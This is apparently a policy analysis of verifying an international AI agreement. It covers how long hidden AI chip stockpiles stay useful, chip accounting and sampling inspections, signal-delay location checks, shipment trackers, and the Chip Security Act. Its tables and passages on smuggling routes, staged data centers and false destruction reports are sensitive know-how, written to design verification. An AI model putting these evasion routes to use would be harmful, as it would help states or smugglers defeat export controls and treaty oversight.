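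A state would probably train its own technicians, if only because inspectors might be watching commercial repair shops. It could also use dead chips for parts. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repairers in China salvaging components from dead boards of banned chips. If an operator revived half its failed chips with parts from the other half, a 9% loss rate would fall to 4.5%, and 319,000 chips would survive ten years instead of 203,000. To prevent such salvage, MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have governments buy broken AI chips cheaply and certify their destruction.

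Software problems would be harder to fix. Part of the H100's improvement over the A100 at Delta seems to come from better drivers, the programs a computer uses to control its chips. A small control processor on the A100s failed 3,857 times, compared with three times on the H100s over a shorter period. Meta lost some storage drives to a bug in their firmware (the software built into a device) that left them unable to save data. A hidden operator might get published updates through a third party, but it couldn't send Nvidia a failing machine to diagnose. MIRI's draft would also require location tracking on chips before they could receive security or performance patches. A hidden operator would presumably stay on the old versions, which would keep running old programs but might not run new ones.

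The Shenzhen repairers' full order books are further evidence against Nvidia's argument that diversion fails without its support. But outside help matters to ordinary operators. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the faults needed vendor repair.

Network equipment can also fail, and one failed switch can leave hundreds of working chips idle. If links lasted five years on average, a hidden site with 5,000 chips and one link each would lose about 1,000 links a year, or nearly three a day. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that US export controls cover high-speed network gear too, but it also lists an Nvidia Quantum-2 switch in a Peking University procurement record.

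Most of these problems would disappear if China hid Huawei chips instead. Huawei could supply firmware, spare boards and switches from its own factories, and Beijing could order it to keep quiet. Huawei's Ascend chips need more power than smuggled Nvidia H100s for the same work, but a state planning to hide chips for ten years might still prefer the Ascends.

### Overtaken by newer chips

In the Plan A scenario, a stock of 500,000 H100e in early 2029 is 0.25% of the world's 200 million. That share shrinks at a rate that depends almost entirely on how fast everyone else adds chips. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI, and each dollar bought more computing power by the end of that period. New capacity worldwide has lately been doubling every nine months. The table assumes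 the hidden stock loses 3% of its chips a year.

| World's total capacity | Hidden share after five years |
|---|---|
| Doubles every nine months | 0.002% |
| Doubles every year | 0.007% |
| Grows 25% a year | 0.07% |
| No new chips, and the same 3% yearly loss | 0.25% |

With yearly doubling, the hidden share falls by a factor of 37, and chip failures cause very little of that drop. Even at a 9% loss rate, the share would be 0.005%, not much below the 0.007% in the table.

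Growth like this can't continue for long. Doubling every year for ten years would turn 200 million H100e into about 200 billion. Running them would take several times the electricity the world generates today, even if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace.

That pace comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers leading systems rather than the whole world. Their performance grew about 2.5-fold a year while their power use doubled each year, so performance per watt rose roughly 25% a year. Performance per chip grew 60% a year. After five more years at those rates, one new chip would do the work of ten H100s, and performance per watt would triple.

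Chips three times as efficient would let a hidden site do three times as much computing with the same electricity. A state that could still get new chips would therefore have a good reason to replace even working ones, but each replacement would require another secret delivery.

### Three years or six?

Investors have been arguing about how many years of use companies should assume when they spread the cost of an AI chip in their accounts. A longer assumed life makes current profits look better, because a $25,000 chip costs about $4,200 a year over six years but $8,300 a year over three. Ground News' *AI's $400 bn problem* describes six years as the traditional figure. According to SpaceDaily, the investor Michael Burry and the Princeton researcher Mihir Kshirsagar think two or three years is more realistic. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of three to six years.

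Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson who disputes the six-year figure, says AI chips run so hot that some burn out. He also says old chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three or four years because Nvidia releases much better ones so often. The Delta records give little support to the claim about burning out, although Meta's chips were used more heavily than Delta's. The fall in price is easier to believe, but it doesn't mean the chips have stopped working.

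Chinese prices show that a chip's value depends only loosely on its age. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. They must have sold for about $27,000 before, or 14% of the $199,000 that Nvidia originally charged for its own eight-chip A100 server, which is the kind of loss Luria describes. When the supply of better chips tightened, the servers' price recovered to about 41% of the original.

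A chip's price or rent depends on what else customers can get. Its accounting life is a forecast of how long the owner will find it worth keeping, and a commercial owner may scrap a working chip to free space and power for a better one. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100 and its share of the server use only about $840 of electricity a year, so an owner with spare power and no better chip to install has good reason to keep it running. A hidden operator under an agreement would often be in that position. Physical life is therefore the better guide to how long a secret stockpile stays useful, and six years may well be too short an estimate.

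### If chip production stopped

MIRI's draft would track new chips, but an agreement could go further and stop factories from making any. Declared chips would then age along with the hidden ones. If both lost 3% a year, after ten years the 500,000 hidden chips would fall to 370,000 and the world's 200 million to 148 million, so the hidden share would still be 0.25%.

The hidden chips' share would change if one group failed faster than the other. If 9% of the hidden chips failed each year because of poor maintenance, compared with 3% of declared chips, the share would drop to 0.14% in ten years. If the hidden chips stayed in boxes and 0.5% failed each year, while declared chips ran under heavy load and 9% failed, it would rise to almost 0.6%.

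Destroying declared chips would have a larger effect. If governments scrapped nine-tenths of the 200 million on the first day, the hidden 500,000 would make up 2.4% of the remaining total. A halt would also end the supply of new spare parts for everyone, so broken chips would become more valuable and governments would have a stronger reason to buy them up.

Under a treaty that limits the size of training runs, the hidden chips' share of the world's computing power matters less, because the limit stays fixed as the world builds more chips. At 30% of their peak speed, as in the earlier calculation, the 203,000 chips left after ten years at a 9% loss rate could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than two and a half hours, if they could all work on one run. Even 1,000 chips would need only about 20 days. It would take decades for enough hidden chips to wear out to protect such a limit.

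### Better algorithms on old chips

While the hardware decays, researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, what the stock can do after t years is proportional to

N(0) · e^(−λt) · gᵗ

At a 9% loss rate, an improvement of about 9.4% a year offsets the failures, and anything faster makes the ageing stock more capable every year. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every two years, the 203,000 chips surviving after ten years could do what would have taken 6.5 million at the start. The halving time is only an illustration, and an agreement that restricted research would presumably lengthen it.

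Old chips might not benefit fully from new methods, because researchers design methods for the hardware they have. For example, DeepSeek used 8-bit floating-point arithmetic to train V3, but the A100 has no circuits for it. Nvidia introduced them in the H100. If a method needed more memory than an H100 has, the operator would have to split the work among more chips. If chip production had stopped, though, lawful researchers would be using the same old chips, so their published methods would also suit the hidden ones.

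Better algorithms would help lawful developers just as much, so they wouldn't bring a hidden project closer to the leaders. But they would let the project build more dangerous models without exceeding a fixed training limit. To address this, MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms and lets the treaty's technical body revise the limits as it learns what models of a given size can do.

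## Counting chips from factory to owner

Since a hidden chip may work for ten years or more, an agreement to limit AI would need a way to notice that it is missing. The usual proposal is chip accounting, which compares the number of chips made with the number that someone can account for:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − declared − exported − retired − destroyed

For a single country, the count of chips made also includes imports. A worldwide count leaves out exports, because each one is another country's import. A result above zero means some chips are missing from the records. It doesn't show who has them, and a clerical error can cause it as easily as a secret project can.

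### What each entry depends on

The chip's designer, the foundry and the packaging company can report different production figures even if all three are honest, because some dies that pass their first test fail in packaging. Inspectors therefore have to decide when a chip counts as made. A factory that reports fewer good dies than it produced is a bigger problem, because the extra chips would also be missing from every later record and the records would show no discrepancy.

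Owners declare the chips they have, and their government adds up the declarations. An owner can cheat by leaving chips out, but declaring chips that aren't at the stated address may be more useful. Suppose a state takes 500,000 chips whose sale Nvidia recorded and moves them to a secret site. The declared total would fall 500,000 short of recorded sales if the state stopped declaring them, but would match if it kept declaring them at their old address. Only an inspection there would then reveal that the chips were missing.

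Exporters and customs authorities record the chips that leave a country. A state could claim to have exported chips that never left, so inspectors would want the importing country to confirm each shipment. A country outside the agreement might not answer. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would normally refuse permission for exports to such countries, which would also make these false claims harder to make.

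Today, the only evidence that a chip has been retired or destroyed is usually the owner's word. If China kept its present share of the world's computing capacity, it would have 16 million H100e in 2029. If 3% of them failed in a year and China reported 9%, a rate that some published failure data would make believable, it could hide 960,000 H100e in that year. MIRI's draft would prevent this by keeping broken and surplus chips on the declaration, counted as working, until inspectors certify their destruction.

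### What a 1% error does

In the Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e in early 2029. Suppose that owners have declared 185 million and destroyed another 13.5 million, and that a state is hiding the remaining 1.5 million, the AI Futures Project's median estimate.

If inspectors' production figure is 1% too low, they start from 198 million H100e. The balance is then minus 500,000, as if owners had declared and destroyed more chips than anyone made, and the calculation no longer shows the secret stock. If the figure is 1% too high, the gap is 3.5 million, and investigators will be looking for two million H100e that never existed. In both cases the error is two million H100e, which is larger than the secret stock and four times the 500,000 H100e of the covert project in the scenario.

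Errors in the other entries make this worse. If the declared total is also uncertain by 1% and the destroyed total by 10%, and the three errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is about three million H100e (the square root of the sum of their squares). To be fairly sure that a gap of 1.5 million was real, inspectors would want a combined error of at most half that, or less than 0.4% of the world total. To be as sure about a gap of 500,000, they would need a combined error of about 0.13% of the world total.

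Errors much larger than this are easy to make. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its estimate of who owns the world's AI chips because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for other owners. The mistake inflated the world total by around a million H100e, or 5%, even though nobody was hiding anything and all the data came from public sources that Epoch AI knew well.

### From revenue to serial numbers

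Outsiders have no access to Nvidia's shipping records, so they estimate shipments from its accounts. Epoch AI takes the AI computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. In late 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said how many Hopper (H100 and H200) and Blackwell chips the company had shipped outside China, which gave the public a way to check the estimates.

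| Shipments to October 2025, outside China | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Both, counted as chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% too low |
| Both, at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip | 10.7 million H100e | 11.5 million H100e | 7% too low |

The total number of chips is very close, but partly because the two errors cancel out. They cancel much less in H100e, since each missing Blackwell chip counts as two and a half Hoppers. A 7% error on 200 million H100e would be about 14 million, more than nine times the stock that the state in the example is hiding.

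The check is also weaker than it looks. Huang's figures are round numbers, and his six million for Blackwell counted dies. Each chip has two, so reading his figure as chips would overstate the total by three million. Epoch AI also raised its assumed Hopper prices partly because of his statement, which brought its count closer to his. The count depends heavily on those prices. Epoch AI puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would pay for 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or five million at $25,000.

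Nvidia is also the easiest company to estimate. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures. Google doesn't say how many of its own AI chips it buys, so Epoch AI estimates what Google spends on them and what each chip costs to make.

Factory records could remove most of this uncertainty because they list individual chips. In the blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya points out that factories burn a unique identifier into every modern processor, and urges TSMC to commit cryptographically to its list of identifiers as soon as possible. TSMC would run the list through a function that turns it into a short string of characters, then publish the string. Nobody could work out the list from the string, but changing a single entry would produce a different string. If TSMC handed over the list years later, investigators would know that nobody had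 altered it since.

This precaution is inexpensive, and there seems to be little reason not to take it. It would not prove that the list was complete on the day TSMC made the commitment, and it wouldn't cover chips from other foundries. Investigators would also have to match TSMC's identifiers with records from companies later in the supply chain to trace each die to its package, the package to its server, and the server to its buyer. A server builder's paperwork normally identifies the machine rather than the dies inside it.

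Once those lists are joined, inspectors can look for identifiers that appear in the factory's list but in no declaration, instead of subtracting one large estimate from another. They can also see who first bought each missing chip. Double counting is easy to spot, because the same identifier appears at two addresses. If one chip in a thousand still went untracked, 200,000 H100e would be unaccounted for worldwide. That is at the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for a hidden stock, and outsiders' current estimates are far less precise.

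### Checking a sample

Inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips on a register of millions, which is too many to inspect individually. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early proposal for verifying rules on AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model in its memory, which an inspector could later retrieve and compare with the developer's records of the training run. Monitoring the supply chain would prevent anyone from amassing a large number of untracked chips, which would otherwise escape inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites Shavit among the earlier work on a register of chips' owners and locations. In its own scheme, inspectors visit the declared data centers and look for a random sample of the chips that should be there.

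If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, a random check has a chance of 1 − f of finding its chip in place. The chance that n checks all do so is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips in a register of 16 million are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The table shows how the number of checks needed grows as the missing share shrinks.

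| Share missing | Chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 million | 29 |
| 1% | 160,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | About 30,000 |

For a given share of missing chips, the size of the register hardly matters. If 1% were missing, 300 checks would work as well on a register of 160 million chips as on one of 16 million. Three thousand checks would still be a modest number for an international inspectorate, and would probably expose the theft of 16,000 chips from the 16 million. That is not much more than the number that begins to matter for frontier training, which is about 10,000.

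The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from the whole register. Choosing buildings at random and checking chips inside them is easier but much less effective. If all the missing chips came from one data center out of 100, and inspectors visited ten, they would have a 10% chance of visiting the right one, however many chips they checked at each. The operator also mustn't have time to bring back missing chips after learning which ones inspectors chose, and each check has to establish that the chip is the registered one rather than a dummy with a copied label.

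More fundamentally, sampling can show that declared chips are where the state says they are, but it can't find chips the state never declared. If China had 16 million chips and declared 14.5 million, inspectors could check a hundred thousand of the declared chips, find every one in place, and still learn nothing about the other 1.5 million.

Inspectors would be more likely to find hidden chips if they sampled a list that the state didn't write. Suppose foreign suppliers had recorded the sale of those 16 million chips to China. If inspectors drew serial numbers from the suppliers' records and asked to see each chip, 31 checks would give a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing 1.5 million. Smuggled chips wouldn't be on that list, because the suppliers recorded them as sales to Singapore or Malaysia. Inspectors could pick those only by sampling worldwide sales records. A hidden stock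 of 1.5 million would be 0.75% of the 200 million chips in those records, so about 400 checks would give the same 95% chance (treating each H100e as one chip).

Those 400 checks would be slow because inspectors would have to follow each chip from its first buyer to its present owner. Some chips would be untraceable for innocent reasons, such as a bankruptcy or a resale without a receipt. If 2% of the world's chips were untraceable for such reasons, the sample would contain about eight of them and about three from the secret stock, and inspectors couldn't tell them apart without further investigation.

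Another way to estimate the share of undeclared chips is to check chips found by chance against the registers. If police and intelligence agencies came across 500 chips in repair shops and on the second-hand market, and ten were not in any register, that would suggest that about 2% of chips are undeclared. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by tagging some fish and counting how many of the next catch carry a tag. This method would probably underestimate a state's secret stock, since chips in a guarded bunker seldom reach a repair shop.

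### Registers, notices and guarded factories

MIRI's draft contains the most detailed rules for such a register. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100e. The declaration would give the cluster's location, the type and number of chips, the links between them and, where available, their serial numbers. Each party would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give the treaty's technical body at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad. The body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it.

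The notices would cover chips that move between updates. Without them, a chip could leave a data center the day after an update and be back before the next one, and both updates would be accurate. With a notice rule, an unannounced lorry full of chips would itself be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove where it was going.

Few rules of this kind exist. Scher and Thiergart thought President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI might require large computing providers to tell American regulators where their AI data centers were, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in existence.

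MIRI also proposes consolidating chips at fewer sites. Large data centers could stay where they are and add inspectors and cameras, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e would move to secured sites. The owners would still own their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer to buy chips or to subsidize electricity for owners who cooperated. That might bring in some of the smuggled chips that companies would otherwise be afraid to report.

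The draft treaty gives authorities 120 days to find all clusters, but the timetable in an appendix allows two years for the smallest. Under that timetable, authorities find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Starting with the largest makes sense because a few big sites hold most of the world's chips. MIRI accepts that a staged approach would give states more opportunities to hide the rest.

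MIRI argues against tracking only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. The world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. In the Plan A scenario, those chips would make up only about a tenth of the total by 2029, but that is still more than ten times the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret stock.

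Monitoring of new chips would begin in the factories, where it would cover high-bandwidth memory, processor dies, testing, packaging and assembly. It would then follow each chip until someone installed it in a declared cluster. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. MIRI's precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for up to 13 years. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips would be harder to monitor because inspectors would have to check small boxes as well as lorries, and different chip packages look much alike from the outside.

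*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a lighter version of the same idea. Companies would document each chip's chain of custody, meaning every change of owner or location between manufacture and destruction, and inspectors would check the documents for a random sample of chips. Owners of small quantities could be exempt. Existing chips would be a challenge, according to the study, though inspectors might be able to reconstruct the histories of many of them.

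Any exemption for small owners leaves some chips uncounted. Under MIRI's draft, parties need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100e, and nobody has to register loose chips. MIRI expects few loose chips to remain once authorities have catalogued the clusters. But someone could acquire 10,000 H100e through 625 purchases of 16, and the draft relies on sellers, informants and domestic police to notice that the buyers were connected.

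### Why follow the chips and not the buildings?

Governments could instead search for secret data centers directly, using satellites and electricity records. Scher and Thiergart recommend using both methods but relying mainly on counting chips, partly because a state could easily hide clusters of 5,000 chips. When they wrote, about 500 data centers had enough power to host a cluster that size.

Searching buildings would also disturb many people for little benefit. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and more than 80% of the power they used at the time went to work other than AI. Some run governments' classified networks, and no state would want foreign inspectors inside those to confirm that they held no AI chips. But fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start where they knew the chips would be.

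*Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise treats the search for sites as a supplement to tracking the chain of custody. Building underground or splitting a project among small clusters can defeat a search, but neither helps evade chain-of-custody checks, because the chips are still missing from their declared address.

Tracking works much less well for an Ascend chip made entirely in China. If the factory never recorded the chip, there is no chain of custody to trace, and a satellite image or an informant may be the only way to find it. MIRI mentions China's growing domestic supply chain only as a caveat to its view that monitoring production is "quite feasible".

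### What nuclear inspectors learned

All of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, a comparison Baker (2023) examines at length in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Under the nonproliferation treaties, states without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks those declarations by measuring the material, confirming the layout of the facilities and keeping them under surveillance. To find material a state may not have declared, the agency relies on tips from national intelligence services and its own analysis, then investigates any suspicious site.

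The original nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the rules. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, states also declare certain non-nuclear sites, and the IAEA can investigate a suspect site much more easily. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, but only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations, and a successful one might still be secret.

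*Verifying International Agreements on AI* bases its framework on the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. Random checks of declared chips test whether a declaration is correct. In Iraq, inspectors put most of their effort into checking correctness and too little into checking completeness.

A state's first declaration is the hardest to test, because inspectors have no earlier total to compare it with. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. IAEA samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, in different years, so it had probably made more than it admitted. South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs and then dismantled them, opened its enrichment plant's old operating records to inspectors. They worked out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced and concluded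 that the amount was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

Inspectors could reconstruct past chip production as they did South Africa's uranium production. This should be easier for Nvidia's chips than it was for uranium, because inspectors could compare the records of the foundry, the memory makers and the server builders. For Chinese chips, they would depend on the factories' own logs of wafers, materials and electricity. They would probably have nothing like the North Korean samples, since a used chipmaking machine doesn't carry physical evidence of how many good dies the factory produced.

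MIRI recommends that governments use their intelligence services to estimate each other's stocks before an agreement takes effect. Governments should keep these estimates secret until the declarations are in. If China knew that the US estimate of its stock was 14.5 million H100e, it could declare that amount and conceal any chips beyond it.

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than fissile material. Plutonium in a processing plant flows through pipes and tanks, so inspectors have to measure it, and every measurement has an error. At a plant that separates eight tonnes a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Chips are separate, individually numbered objects, so a count of them can in principle be exact. Losing track of a few chips also doesn't matter, unlike losing track of a few kilograms of plutonium.

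In other ways, chips are harder to track than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. A lost AI chip gives off nothing when switched off, and a server full of AI chips looks like any other computer from a distance. Chips also have far more legitimate owners than plutonium, and many of those owners bought theirs before anyone thought of keeping a register.

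The number of sites to watch would be less of an obstacle. According to MIRI, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If an agreement gathered most of the world's AI chips into a few hundred large data centers, the inspectors' task would be about the same size.

The table below shows how the count applies to each way of building a secret stock, assuming that suppliers open their records and inspectors can check what owners declare.

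| Route | What the count would catch | When | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies and resellers | Serial numbers in factory records that no owner declares | After the first declarations | Who has the chips now |
| Diversion by a cloud company, as some suspect at Megaspeed | The gap between chips shipped to the company and chips at its sites | When inspectors compare the two lists | Chips that leave after a check, until the next one |
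| Renting chips abroad | The chips themselves, in the host country's declaration | At each update of the register | Who is using them, and for what |
| Buying before the agreement | Recorded imports that the state leaves out | After the first declarations | Chips whose sales records are lost or false |
| Stockpiling parts, like the TSMC dies that reached Huawei | Dies and memory that never appear in a finished chip | When inspectors compare parts sold with chips packaged | Parts with no surviving sales records |
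| Under-reporting at a state's own factory | Wafers, scrap and memory that don't match the reported output | During a factory audit, possibly years later | Chips left out of every record consistently |
| False reports of dead chips | Chips with no certificate of destruction | At the next update | Working chips whose numbers someone has put on scrap |
| Many small purchases | Repeated sales to connected buyers | When sellers' records are compared | Purchases through buyers with no visible connection |

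## Inspections, location checks and informants after the sale

A register can record an owner and address for every chip, but someone can move a chip the day after its owner reports it. To check whether a chip is still there, a seller or government can send someone to look, have the chip answer an electronic challenge, hide a tracker in the shipment, or talk to people who have handled the machines.

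### Visits

A visit by Commerce Department officials is a good way to discover that a buyer doesn't exist, as with Metacarbon in Singapore, but it is a much weaker check on real companies. Megaspeed kept importing advanced chips after agents visited it, and brokers allegedly prepared dummy servers for the inspection of Company-1.

BIS has few people to send on inspections. Grunewald and Fist put its whole budget at $191 million in mid-2025, when the White House was asking Congress for $313 million. The 1,077 posts requested for fiscal 2027 would double the export-control workforce, so BIS probably has a little over 500 people now, many of whom write rules or process licences.

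An officer who made two site visits a week would make about 100 a year, so five officers could make a yearly visit to each of the roughly 500 data centers that Scher and Thiergart thought had enough power for 5,000 AI chips. Even a small agency could therefore cover the biggest sites. The gaps between visits are a harder problem, because inspectors can confirm only that certain machines were there on the day they visited.

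A staged data center, like those DeepSeek's suppliers allegedly used, is most likely to pass inspection if the seller checks soon after delivery. If smugglers run the machines there for six weeks before sending them to China, an inspector who visits during that time will find everything in order. An inspector who visits on a random day in the first year has about an 88% chance of finding the site empty.

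Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the main American bill on the subject calls only for "periodic" audits. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, wants random or short-notice inspections, since an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. The reasoning is right, but such inspections are hard to arrange abroad because American officers normally need the host government's permission, and word may reach the owner while they wait.

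### How a chip can show where it is

Satellite navigation may seem the obvious way to locate a chip, but the signals are weak inside a data center and easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours timing how long a chip takes to answer a message. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
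3. The server stops the clock and checks that this chip signed this number. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light, so

maximum distance in km = (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2) × 200

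Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur challenges a chip that should be in a Malaysian data center, and the reply arrives after six milliseconds. The signal took at most three milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 600 kilometres if the signal travelled through fibre. A radio link can be faster, but even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip must be within 900 kilometres. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip isn't there. It could be in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away.

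| Round trip | Farthest through fibre | Farthest at the speed of light | Could the chip be in mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | No |
| 16 ms | 1,600 km | 2,400 km | Only with a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

The time the chip spends signing also counts towards the delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the distance limit for fibre. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip in Shanghai can't pass a strict test from Kuala Lumpur by itself.

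Location checks based on signal delay often fail chips that are where their owners say they are, because internet traffic takes roundabout routes. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. A delay that long is consistent with a chip being anywhere on Earth. IAPS expects that a test that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum might wrongly fail more than half of the chips it checks.

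More landmarks would reduce these failures, because a server closer to the chip gets a faster reply. IAPS thinks several would be enough for a region far from China and Russia, such as South America, while parts of East Asia would need one for each big city. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could cover the world with good accuracy. It also quotes a former Intel engineer, Petrie, who thinks Nvidia could add location verification through a firmware update without much work.

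### When a chip doesn't answer

The signature identifies the chip only if the secret key has never left it. If someone copied the key to a computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer location checks while the chip ran in Shanghai. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

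The chip also has to be switched on, connected and running the right software, and its owner has to allow it to respond. A chip that is in a box, broken or in a data center cut off from the internet can't respond. A missing response is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what happened to the chip. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips would have failed to respond whether they were in a warehouse, where Nvidia says it found the hardware, or in transit to China.

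Some chips will fail to respond to location checks for ordinary reasons, such as faults, maintenance and late installation. If these kept 2% of a cloud company's 50,000 chips from responding at any time, that would be 1,000 chips, and a smuggler could remove a few hundred without making the rate look unusual. A deadline would help. For example, each owner could have 30 days to get an unresponsive chip working or show it to an inspector.

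Missing the deadline needs to carry a penalty. IAPS mentions chips that would stop working, or slow down, if nobody could verify their location. Grunewald and Fist suggest a milder condition, that BIS let foreign owners import more chips only if they regularly prove their existing chips are not in China.

Stopping shipments to buyers whose machines don't respond to location checks would hurt repeat buyers most. Company-1 spent an average of about $310 million a quarter with Super Micro for two years. If Super Micro had stopped shipping when a quarter's machines failed to respond, the alleged scheme might have ended after one or two quarters instead of eight. A shell company that planned to place a single order and disappear would lose nothing from a halt in later shipments.

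### Nvidia's software and the government's trackers

At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to Faisal. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers can use to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software relies on server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In Southeast Asia, cloud companies reportedly already had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

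Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 1.5% of the seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, and it has shipped many more since. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and didn't say what would happen to companies that refused.

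Voltgrid News also reports that the signed identification works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, which would leave out about four million Hoppers. The obstacle may be in Nvidia's software rather than in the older chips, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of the timing method on H100s. None of this would help find chips already smuggled into China unless their current owners chose to install the software.

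Nvidia introduced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their own machines. At the time, the company would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

American officials have also hidden trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers that they suspected might go to China, according to a Reuters report summarised by Nusca (2025) in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*. Some trackers were the size of a smartphone and others were much smaller. Officials used them only for shipments already under investigation, and the manufacturers may not have known about them.

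A tracker can show investigators the route a server took, which neither a visit nor a timed reply can. It works while the server is switched off and needs no help from the owner. But the devices were typically in the packaging, so they would show where the box went, not necessarily where the server went. In the Super Micro case, a logistics firm allegedly moved the machines into unmarked boxes in Southeast Asia, and a tracker in the original packaging would probably have stopped there. Investigators also need some other way to identify which shipments to suspect.

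### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have required advanced chips to carry "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a slower version in March 2026. Rehman reads that version as letting the Commerce Department choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including timed location checks and on-site audits. On that reading, Commerce could carry out the law with audits alone.

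The committee's version gives Commerce a year to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original. It allows two years for a study of stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if Commerce chooses to. If the bill becomes law this month on those terms, Commerce could take until December 2027 to impose the basic requirement and until late 2030 to require the stronger mechanisms. At recent growth rates, the world's stock of AI chips will have more than doubled by December 2027.

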